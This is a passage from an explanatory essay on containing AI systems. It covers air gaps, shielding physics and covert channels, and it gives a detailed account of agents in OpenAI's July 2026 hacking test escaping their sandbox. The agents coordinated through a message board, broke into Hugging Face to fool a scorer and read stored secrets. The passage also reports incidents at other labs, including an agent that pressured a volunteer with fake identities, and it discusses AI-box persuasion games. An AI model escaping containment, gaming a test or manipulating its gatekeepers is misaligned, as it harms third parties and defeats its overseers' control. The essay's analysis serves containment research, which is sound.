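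A data diode is less useful for an AI than for a power station. The station can point the diode outwards, so that engineers elsewhere can read its temperatures but nobody can send it commands. If the drug company did that, the model could send out anything. An inward diode would let in measurements but block everything going out, including the suggestions the company wants. The chemists would have to read those off a screen in the same room or carry them out by hand, as they would with an air gap.

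Many AI systems also need far more data than a person could carry across the gap. A centrifuge controller can run the same program for months, but an agent that writes software may need documentation, test results or ready-made code packages every few minutes. If somebody had to check and carry each one, an afternoon's work could take weeks. Developers therefore have a strong reason to replace the person with an automatic connection, which removes the air gap.

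OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 in which the models could download approved software packages through an internal service. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said this connection meant the environment was not truly sealed off. She also called sandboxes "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems, including the kind found in nuclear power plants, which often have air gaps. She said the nuclear industry's idea of safety is "so different from what big tech considers safe".

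Natanz was a nuclear site too, so following nuclear practice doesn't guarantee that an air gap will hold. Power plants can also isolate their control systems more easily, because those systems do much the same job for decades, while an AI company changes its models all the time and sells access to them over the internet. That is a reasonable excuse for connecting a product that customers use every day, but a weaker one for connecting a test of dangerous abilities. Before such a test, staff can copy the software packages the model is likely to need, check them and carry them in. The test would take longer to prepare, and the model would have to work without any packages that staff hadn't anticipated.

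## A test environment that was meant to be offline: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, with a timeline that gives many events to the minute. No other failure of AI isolation has such a detailed public record.

The test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. To find out the most the models could do, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so safety depended much more on the environment around the agents.

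Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The sandbox was also supposed to keep agents away from OpenAI's internal systems and from one another. But OpenAI let the agents request software packages from an internal service, which stored copies of packages and could fetch more from the internet. OpenAI did this partly for safety, because the agents would otherwise have had to contact public websites themselves.

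### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

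By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some internet access the rules didn't allow. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any decision to stop anything at that point.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept using the service heavily for another week, until it failed under the load late on 4 July.

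This time the responders found that agents had taken control of the service. On 5 July the responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the flaws they had found and brought a rebuilt version online. Cyber-security tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

The repairs worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet. Over the next few days they used further flaws in the service that nobody had known about.

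### Three weeks in July

| Date | What happened | Days since agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | 0 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and run their own code on 41 of its production servers | 3–5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 8 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, and staff begin stopping the test runs | 11 |
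| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new runs of the test and finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | 12 |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the research model and its close relatives shut down and their weights locked away | 15 |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family | 21 |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one production server (a server that runs a company's live service) to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

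OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay the three investigators, two of whom work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

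The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Their notes show that they expected it to check how they had got each answer. Early news reports said they were trying to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that they already had a way to produce answers without solving the tasks. They had little chance of passing honestly. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

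The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of who knew what, and when, comes largely from the company.

### What "isolated" meant

OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated", according to Booth. The agents couldn't contact the internet directly, but they could contact a package service that was connected to it. If the environment had been air-gapped, agents that took over the package service would have controlled one more machine but still had no network path out.

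The incident shows that a sandbox described as "isolated" can still have a connected service. OpenAI didn't use a true air gap, so the incident isn't evidence of whether one would hold.

The repairs in early July also show why it is risky to rely on fixing known flaws. Staff fixed the flaws they had found, but agents were online again within about a day of the tests resuming. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, but that nobody could patch against everything a creative AI might do. Removing the connection also protects against undiscovered flaws.

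OpenAI now accepts that having no direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach and exploit shared services. It is adding independent layers of network controls, and it wants to prevent agents from changing their own network limits even after they have taken over a machine. This still isn't an air gap, because high-risk tests may use a service that supplies saved internet content if a task needs it. That access is more limited than before, but the service is still software that a capable agent could attack.

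### Stopping worked once staff ordered it

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. OpenAI's report describes no resistance from the agents and no attempt to copy the model's weights elsewhere. The test ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, and no customer was waiting for the results. Under those conditions, the company could stop the agents by ending their runs.

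But the order came nearly twelve days after the agents got online and six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face, too late to protect the company. The attack had already slowed on 12 July, when many agents reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Those runs ended in the ordinary way, and this seems to have slowed the attack more than any decision OpenAI made. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer.

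Even the five and a half hours on 19 July gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They did this less than three hours after the alert, then went on to gain administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. OpenAI's new pause rule sets a limit of 30 minutes after an alert. If staff had paused the runs within that limit, the agents would have stopped about two hours before they read the secrets.

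Staff had an even better opportunity on 27 June. Stopping an internal test would have wasted little more than time and computing power. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to continue. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about suspicious network activity could look like a normal part of the test.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It plans to specify who can pause or end a run, and to build tools that stop every test of a given kind at once. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert.

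Ending the runs did not undo what the agents had done. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. What an agent leaves behind can also make later agents more dangerous, even after it has stopped running. On 19 July, before the stop, agents running a different model had found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

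OpenAI also had trouble finding every version of the research model. The version that staff shut down on 29 July was a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, and was receiving little traffic. The report does not link it to the attack. OpenAI took six days longer to find this version than the others, even though it was searching its own systems for its own model.

The agents showed little sign of trying to stay switched on. Wijk and colleagues found that some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts at the test, and several crashed or ended their own runs while passing useful results to the others. This fits the idea that an agent loses little by being shut down if its copies will continue the work. So stopping a few agents would probably have achieved little while hundreds of others could use what they had learned.

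### Loss of control, cheating or poor design

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, treated the incident as a warning about losing control of AI. He asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain one at this level. The incident shows that OpenAI failed to contain the model, but it doesn't show that nobody could have. The environment had already failed in May and June, and OpenAI kept using the service through which it had failed. Hobbhahn's worry is still reasonable, because a leading developer had several warnings and missed their importance.

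Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cyber-security at the University of Surrey, disagrees that the agent went rogue and thinks it simply cheated. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hobbhahn replies in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

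The later investigation supports Hobbhahn on this point. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had been told to use only the intended flaw, and that they acknowledged in their notes that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Woodward spoke a month before those findings came out, but he was right that the agents were pursuing a test score and had no separate plan to escape. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results through tools they weren't supposed to use, which could teach a model to cheat without making it want to escape.

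The agents' motive made little difference to the people running Hugging Face's servers, but it matters more for prevention, because a developer can reduce cheating by removing impossible tasks and giving clearer instructions. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside the permitted targets fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven agents might never have found one another, but a single successful agent could still do harm.

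Heidy Khlaaf, who had pointed out that the package service left the environment unsealed, saw the incident mainly as a failure of design. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the environment seemed poorly sandboxed and poorly monitored. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, said OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the test, though he didn't know the details of its setup. OpenAI's timeline supports this criticism, since the agents needed the package service to get out and OpenAI staff had seen agents misuse it weeks earlier.

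These readings are compatible. The agents cheated, the environment had a way out, and OpenAI lost control of them for a time. The disagreement is about how well better design would contain stronger models. The July incident can't settle that, because this environment had an obvious weakness. An escape from an environment with no network connection would be much stronger evidence for Hobbhahn's concern.

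### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a test connected to the internet. It later found a fourth case. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), one of Meta's models attacked a third party's service, and Meta blamed a similar mistake by Irregular, the outside company running its test.

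Google had a comparable incident in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems, and Google said the model stopped once it determined they were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In these cases human error had left the internet connection open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get around the controls.

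METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The total combines these behaviours, so it doesn't show how often agents escape.

An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it could stop agents quickly. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't need to escape. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

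AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

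## What a Faraday cage blocks and what it lets through

The AI agents that got into other organisations' systems in 2026 used network connections that a Faraday cage would have left in place. A cage helps against the risks that remain after an air gap has removed the cables, such as a wireless chip that somebody forgot or hid, and faint fields that a sensitive receiver nearby can pick up.

### How metal weakens a field

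Metal contains electrons that can move freely. When a steady electric field reaches a closed metal box, it pushes electrons towards one side and leaves the other side short of them. The displaced electrons create their own field, which points the opposite way inside the box. They keep moving until the two fields cancel there, so even thin foil blocks a steady electric field completely.

Radio waves are harder to block because their fields reverse millions or billions of times a second. The metal's surface reflects most of the wave. The rest drives currents in the metal, and these weaken the wave as it travels further in, turning its energy into heat. The distance over which the field falls to about 37 per cent of its strength (1/e, where e is about 2.718) is the skin depth:

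δ = √(2ρ / (ωμ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity (how strongly it opposes a current), ω is the field's frequency multiplied by 2π, and μ is the metal's permeability (how strongly it responds to a magnetic field). A field therefore dies out over a shorter distance if it changes faster, or if the metal conducts better or is more magnetic.

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB reduces a signal's power tenfold. Power is proportional to the square of the field, so reducing the field itself tenfold takes 20 dB. The windowless metal siding in Vermeer's study for RAND reduced the field by that much. Decibels add, so two layers of metal that each absorb 20 dB absorb 40 dB together. Metal one skin depth thick absorbs about 8.7 dB.

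The table applies the formula to a copper sheet 1 millimetre thick.

| Frequency | Where it is used | Skin depth in copper | Absorption in 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hertz | Mains electricity | 9.3 mm | 0.9 dB |
| 20 kilohertz | Radio messages to submarines | 0.46 mm | 19 dB |
| 1 megahertz | Medium-wave radio | 0.066 mm | 130 dB |
| 1 gigahertz | Mobile phones | 0.002 mm | 4,200 dB |

At 50 hertz the sheet absorbs only about a tenth of the field. At 1 megahertz it lets through about one ten-trillionth of the power. Real rooms fall far short of the figure for 1 gigahertz, because waves get in and out through the gap around a door or along a wire, while no measurable amount passes through the metal. At the frequencies that phones and Wi-Fi use, builders therefore gain nothing from thicker copper and have to concentrate on the gaps and wires.

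### Why slow magnetic fields get through

A copper box blocks a steady electric field but not a steady magnetic one. Copper's free electrons rearrange to cancel the electric field, and it has no magnetic equivalent of them. It can oppose a magnetic field only through the currents that a changing field drives in it, and slower changes drive weaker currents. A constant field drives none, so a compass still works inside a Faraday cage, as the security researcher Mordechai Guri and colleagues point out in *ODINI* (2018).

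Thicker copper absorbs more, but the thickness needed at low frequencies is impractical. To absorb 100 dB at 50 hertz, a copper wall would have to be about 11 centimetres thick. Iron works better even though it conducts only about a seventh as well, because its permeability can be 10,000 times greater. That makes its skin depth about 38 times shorter, so a millimetre of such iron absorbs about 35 dB at 50 hertz. Ordinary steel is less magnetic and absorbs less. Magnetic metals also weaken a constant field by carrying much of it through the walls and around the space inside.

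### Wire mesh shields less than textbooks said

Many people picture a Faraday cage as a wire mesh, like the screen in the door of a microwave oven. *Mathematics of the Faraday Cage* (Chapman, Hewett and Trefethen, 2015) found hardly any calculations to support what physics books often implied until recently, that a mesh works almost as well as solid metal once the wires are reasonably close together. The best-known calculation, in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, was wrong.

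The three Oxford mathematicians modelled the cage as a ring of parallel wires with an electric charge outside, and calculated the field at the centre. The table shows that field as a share of its strength without the cage. The thick wires have a radius one hundredth that of the cage, and the thin wires one ten-thousandth.

| Number of wires | Field left with thick wires | Field left with thin wires |
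|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 58% |
| 20 | 14% | 38% |
| 40 | 4.6% | 22% |
| 80 | 0.9% | 11% |

In the model, once there are many thin wires, doubling their number only halves the field, whereas Feynman had predicted that the field would fall exponentially as the wires got closer together. The field left inside is roughly proportional to |log r|/n, where n is the number of wires and r is their radius. Eighty thin wires leave 11 per cent of the field, which is only 19 dB of shielding.

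Mesh performs poorly because crowding charge onto a thin wire takes energy. On a solid ring, charge spreads out until it cancels the outside field exactly. Chapman and colleagues calculated that if the charges on 20 separate points matched that arrangement, only about 0.0005 per cent of the field would remain. On real wires, too little charge builds up, so part of the outside field remains. James Clerk Maxwell worked this out correctly in 1873 for an infinite flat row of wires, but Chapman and colleagues knew of nobody who had followed it up.

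One narrow gap in an otherwise solid shell lets in much less of the field than a mesh does. The leaked field is proportional to the square of the gap's width, so halving the width cuts the leak to a quarter.

These results are for steady electric fields in two dimensions. The team expected similar results in three dimensions, and generally weaker shielding against radio waves. Waves much shorter than the spacing between the wires pass through. Longer waves can resonate if they fit the size of the cage, which means they bounce back and forth inside and build up, as sound does in an organ pipe. *Homogenized boundary conditions and resonance effects in Faraday cages* (2016), a later mathematical study, found that at such a resonance the cage can make the wave stronger than it would be without a cage.

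A phone inside a closed microwave oven will often ring when called. The oven's shielding blocks enough of the cooking power to be safe, but phones work with such weak signals that one may still ring when 99.9 per cent of the signal's power (30 dB) is blocked.

The mesh result surprised engineers less than physicists. Ali Niknejad, who works on high-frequency electronics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Physics World, in *Are Faraday cages less effective than previously thought?*, that people in his field had known for some time to use solid metal. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt professionally built rooms, but more reason to doubt improvised shielding, since chicken wire wrapped around a server might well leave its Wi-Fi working.

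### A real shielded room

A professionally built shielded room has walls, floor and ceiling of continuous sheet metal, but people, air, electricity and usually data have to pass through them.

*RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007) is a guide specification from the US Army Corps of Engineers that the Navy, the Air Force and NASA also use. It lets the designer choose either 50 or 100 dB of protection against electric fields and radio waves, from 14 kilohertz up to 1 or 10 gigahertz. Rooms in the 100 dB class usually have welded steel walls. Bolted panels are for the 50 dB class, and for rooms that need to last no more than ten years or may have to move.

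The default requirement for magnetic fields at 14 kilohertz is only 20 dB of attenuation, and it rises to the full figure at higher frequencies. A few millimetres of steel should absorb far more than 20 dB at 14 kilohertz, so the requirement is probably low to allow for leaks at seams and doors.

The door is a large hole in the shield that has to seal completely every time it closes. In one common design, a brass blade slides between two rows of springy metal fingers, so metal touches metal all the way round. USACE requires the door to shield 10 or 20 dB better than the room as a whole and to survive 100,000 openings. Some rooms have a small lobby with a shielded door at each end and an interlock that normally prevents anyone from opening both at once.

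Any metal wire that passes through the wall acts as an aerial on both sides. The specification therefore requires a filter on each power, data and signal line, including those for the lights and the fire alarm. A power filter lets the low-frequency mains current through and blocks higher-frequency signals.

Air comes in through metal tubes that are too narrow for the waves to travel along. For example, a tube 1 centimetre wide and 5 centimetres long weakens a 10-gigahertz wave by about 130 dB. Builders pack many of these tubes together in a honeycomb.

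A glass fibre can carry data through a similar tube. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so the fibre needs no filter and barely weakens the shielding. But it can carry billions of bits a second, and if it connects to the internet, the shielding doesn't keep the room's computers offline. Operators can restrict the link only at the ends of the fibre, with a device such as a data diode. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes one-way diodes and strict internal partitions for buildings designed to protect AI models from the most capable governments.

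Shielded rooms often block less than their metal could. The US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) requires testers to measure the shielding around the whole door frame and at every duct, filter and accessible joint. The lowest reading counts as the result for the entire room. Where possible, testers should put the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, which measures how well the room blocks outgoing signals. This is also the direction that matters for a contained AI.

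*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* (In Compliance Magazine) compares measurements from two American secure facilities. One was built to the NSA specification. The other had shielding foil between layers of plasterboard, shielded doors, power filters and treated pipes, but it had windows. The first outperformed the second by at least 55 dB on average and by as much as 80 dB, which is a factor of 100 million in power. Screws through the foil are a common cause of leaks, and a plumber who hangs pipes from a foil-covered ceiling may put hundreds of holes in it.

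These differences determine whether a hidden Wi-Fi transmitter would work. The transmitter emits about a tenth of a watt, and an aerial one metre away collects roughly a ten-thousandth of that. A wall with 50 dB of shielding would still leave the receiver about a hundred times the minimum signal power it needs, while 100 dB would make the signal about a thousand times too weak. A more sensitive receiver might still detect a much slower transmission, so increasing the shielding first slows the link and only later stops it.

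A shielded room is also hard to add later. USACE advises designers to plan the shield before almost anything else in the building, because leaving it until later raises costs and causes structural problems. Nobody could build a shield around a data centre after an AI has started behaving suspiciously.

Even the best of these rooms can let sound through. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that no door on the market offers both 100 dB of radio shielding and the soundproofing that secure facilities usually need, so designers install two doors, one for each purpose.

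### The circuit that became a radio

People sometimes cite a laboratory accident as evidence that a clever system could invent its own radio. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer designed electronic circuits using an evolutionary algorithm. The program generated candidate designs, built each one by setting switches on a special circuit board, and measured how well it worked. It then combined and altered the best designs to produce the next set.

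Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. The program had ten transistors but no capacitors, which engineers normally use for timing. A random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates, so at first every candidate would have scored nothing. To get the search started, Layzell also gave points for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

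Ten of the twenty runs produced a working oscillator. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. When Layzell examined them, they seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The program took its measurements over two-thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough during that time to earn a good score.

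Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Others worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because it had become part of the circuit.

The experiment shows that an automated search can exploit physical effects its designers never considered because those effects raise its score. The search doesn't have to know any physics or intend to escape. Any list of the ways a signal could get into or out of a room is therefore likely to be incomplete.

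It is much weaker evidence that an AI could transmit its way out of a box. The circuits only received and amplified whatever signal was there, and nothing suggests that they extracted information from it. The search could also rewire its hardware and test each attempt, whereas a language model runs on chips whose wiring is fixed. The results were also fragile. In one of the working oscillators, swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

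A Faraday cage might not have prevented the accident either. It would have blocked signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, but the computer running the search would have been inside the cage with the circuit.

### Signals that pass through shielding

Research on covert channels, which pass information through something never meant to carry it, gives closer support to Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might send radio waves from its own circuitry. In *ODINI*, Guri and colleagues showed that software on a computer inside a Faraday cage could send data to a nearby receiver using slow magnetic fields. *PowerHammer* (2018), a paper on data leaking along power lines, describes an earlier demonstration in which an ordinary smartphone close to the computer served as the magnetic receiver. Channels that use light have worked over hundreds of metres, though a solid metal wall would block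 them.

All this work took place in laboratories, and ESET's review of 17 real attack toolkits found none that used such signals. The researchers had to get their own software onto the isolated computer and put a receiver within range of it. A suspected AI would already be on the computer, but it would still need a receiver outside, either one that somebody put there or a phone that it or an accomplice had already taken over.

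An operator can reduce the magnetic field that reaches a receiver without adding shielding, by keeping people and equipment away from the outside of the room. Close to a small magnetic source, the field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so a receiver ten metres away gets about a thousandth of the field that it would get at one metre. Achieving the same 60 dB reduction with copper would take a thickness of more than six centimetres at 50 hertz.

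Phones inside the room are a bigger problem. However good the shielding, a phone could pick up a signal there and store it until its owner went home. Operators of secure rooms can avoid this by making visitors leave their phones outside.

### Half a minute or 250 years

Slowly changing fields pass through metal most easily, but they can usually carry only a few bits at a time. How much this matters depends on the size of what the AI, or an accomplice, sends. The table compares a two-page message of about 4,000 characters with a one-terabyte file containing a trillion-weight model.

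| Link | Bits per second | Two-page message | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow covert channel | 10 | 53 minutes | 25,000 years |
| Faster covert channel | 1,000 | 32 seconds | 250 years |
| Wi-Fi | 100 million | Less than a thousandth of a second | 22 hours |
| Data-centre cable | 10 billion | Less than a thousandth of a second | 13 minutes |

Covert channels at these speeds could not carry out a large model's weights in any useful time, even with no cage, whereas Wi-Fi could do it in a day. A good shielded room therefore protects the weights mainly against ordinary wireless equipment that should not be there. Removing every wireless chip would give much the same protection for less money, as long as staff could be sure they had found them all. The think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that thieves cannot memorise a model's weights or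 pass them on by word of mouth, as they could an idea or an algorithm, and that the size of the file makes it harder to smuggle out unnoticed.

Short messages are much harder to stop. Even at 10 bits per second, a 16-character password (128 bits) would take only 13 seconds to send. A request for help or a few lines of code would also be short enough to send at that speed. An operator worried about short messages has to guard against slowly changing magnetic fields as well as radio waves, which requires magnetic metal, empty space around the room, or both.

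An AI has little need for a covert channel, though, if its operators read its answers. If the drug company put its air-gapped computer in a welded steel room with 100 dB of shielding, the model could still include two pages of text in the suggestions that the chemists carry out, and a chemist could leave with the weights on a drive.

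## The people and results that connect a sealed AI to the world

The drug company runs its model only for the suggestions that chemists take out of the steel room, so thicker walls and fewer cables can't close that route.

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the problem of confining a program. Yampolskiy explains in *The AI containment problem* that Lampson distinguished covert channels from legitimate ones that designers provide on purpose, such as a text terminal. Lampson worried about a program leaking its user's data to someone else. A message from a dangerous AI can do harm even when it reaches only its intended recipient.

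### Safe but useless

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal he called a leakproof singularity. Developers would create AIs inside a simulated world that nothing could leak out of, and study them there before deciding whether to give them access to the real one. Chalmers himself pointed out that developers learn nothing from a simulation unless they observe it, and that anything they observe is information that has leaked out.

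Chalmers also wanted to stop information from leaking in, because a system far more intelligent than people could learn from human writing how to persuade them to release it. Today's language models don't meet this condition, since developers train them on huge amounts of human writing. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worth using for early, weaker systems, so that people could observe them for a while without giving them control over anything.

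In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a less strict arrangement called an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. If people act on its answers, it can do harm without an internet connection.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an extreme case of this dilemma in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their book. If developers buried the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them, the AI would be "safe, but useless", because it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything.

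Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine that the AI may talk to just one person, Alice, through whom its owners hope to obtain a miraculous new technology. Alice would have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because no human could have designed the technology. At that point, they argue, Alice is serving as the AI's arms and legs.

Yudkowsky and Soares say Alice can do her job exactly as her employers intended, without breaking a rule or changing her mind, and still build something harmful. Readers often take the argument to mean that a clever enough AI could talk anybody into anything. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could, but they say their point is more general.

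An AI could persuade its gatekeeper, the person who controls what goes into and out of the sealed system, to do something forbidden, such as plugging in a network cable. It could also hand over work that the gatekeeper is allowed to accept but can't fully check. Even a gatekeeper immune to persuasion would pass on a harmful design if it looked sound.

How much safety people lose by using a sealed AI's results depends on how well they can check those results, and some are much easier to check than others. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people lose the safety once they let the AI affect the world is therefore too strong as a general rule.

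### What a checker could establish

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the numbers or know how they found them.

A new drug is much harder to check. If the model gives chemists a molecule and a recipe, they can make a small amount, confirm with standard instruments that it is the right molecule, and measure any impurities that the instruments can detect. Tests on cells and animals would show whether the drug acts on its target and whether ordinary doses are poisonous. Trials would then show how patients respond.

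No trial can show that a drug is harmless, though. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a particular serious side effect, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million later patients would suffer 1,000 serious cases. A two-year trial also cannot detect harm that begins in the fifth year.

Regulators accept this uncertainty with ordinary drugs, but the people who design those drugs aren't usually trying to hide a danger. An accidental side effect is as likely to appear during a trial as at any other time, but a capable designer who knew how the trial worked could choose a harm that it would miss. The safety record of past drugs is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a molecule designed by an AI that might be hostile.

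Code is quicker to test than a drug, but it can have far more cases to try. Suppose the chemists ask for a short program that takes two readings, each stored as a 32-bit number, and sets the temperature of a reaction vessel. The two readings have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. If the program overheats the vessel for just one combination, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it.

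When a program is short, reading the code works better than testing it. A programmer would wonder why a temperature controller treats one pair of readings differently from all the others. In a program of 100,000 lines, a reviewer could easily miss the same flaw, or might find it and take it for an ordinary mistake.

The company could also demand a mathematical proof that the program never sets the temperature above a certain limit. No method can settle this question for every possible program, but engineers can insist on a program simple enough for such a proof. The proof would cover every pair of readings, but not dangers that nobody thought to specify, such as cooling the vessel too fast.

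Sometimes the chemists don't have to trust the code. A separate cut-out on the vessel, which they buy elsewhere and the program can't control, would turn off the heat at a fixed temperature. They can't add a similar safeguard to a drug once a patient has swallowed it.

A sealed AI is therefore safest to use for answers that people can verify and work whose effects they can limit. But people want a superhuman system mostly for results they could not have produced themselves, and those are often the hardest for them to check.

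### Yudkowsky's five games

Persuasion is the better-known danger, largely because of a role-playing game Yudkowsky devised in 2002. One player plays an AI in a box and the other plays its gatekeeper. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI against people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and promised to pay them if they held out.

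Nathan Russell, who would have received 10 dollars for refusing, let Yudkowsky out in March 2002. Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that David McFadzean, who would have received 20 dollars, also let him out that July, after a conversation of around four hours. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three later games for higher stakes, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could convince them. He won one, lost two and then stopped.

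Neither player may reveal what happened in the conversation, and Yudkowsky has disclosed only that he used no special trick and did it "the hard way". He explained that he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced. His worry was reasonable. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a game that the AI player won, and one commenter replied that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did.

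Secrecy also prevents anyone from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have met an argument that would work on most people, or may not have taken the game's stakes seriously. Hal Finney, a reader of the mailing list, asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and suggested questioning them in public beforehand. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would propose it next time.

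Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His opponents were not chosen at random, and even if they had been, three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. Two of the three gatekeepers who played for larger sums did not let the AI out. Perhaps people resist harder when more is at stake, but three games are too few to tell.

Other players have had mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one defeat. In the comments on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, one gatekeeper claims never to have lost, and a reader says they would give the same refusal to every offer.

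*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* also questions whether an AI could talk its way out. Prison guards seldom release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than they are, so a few hours of talk can't usually be enough. But the comparison has a weakness, because the drug company keeps its model for advice, while a prison doesn't depend on its inmates for any.

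The rules also favour the AI player in ways that a real laboratory could change. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and can't consult friends or a committee. Asking for a week to think doesn't help, because the AI player can declare that the week has passed. But the AI player is human, and a superhuman system might do much better.

Under the game's rules, the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game tests only whether the gatekeeper will knowingly open the box, so it is irrelevant to Alice's problem.

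### What large experiments found

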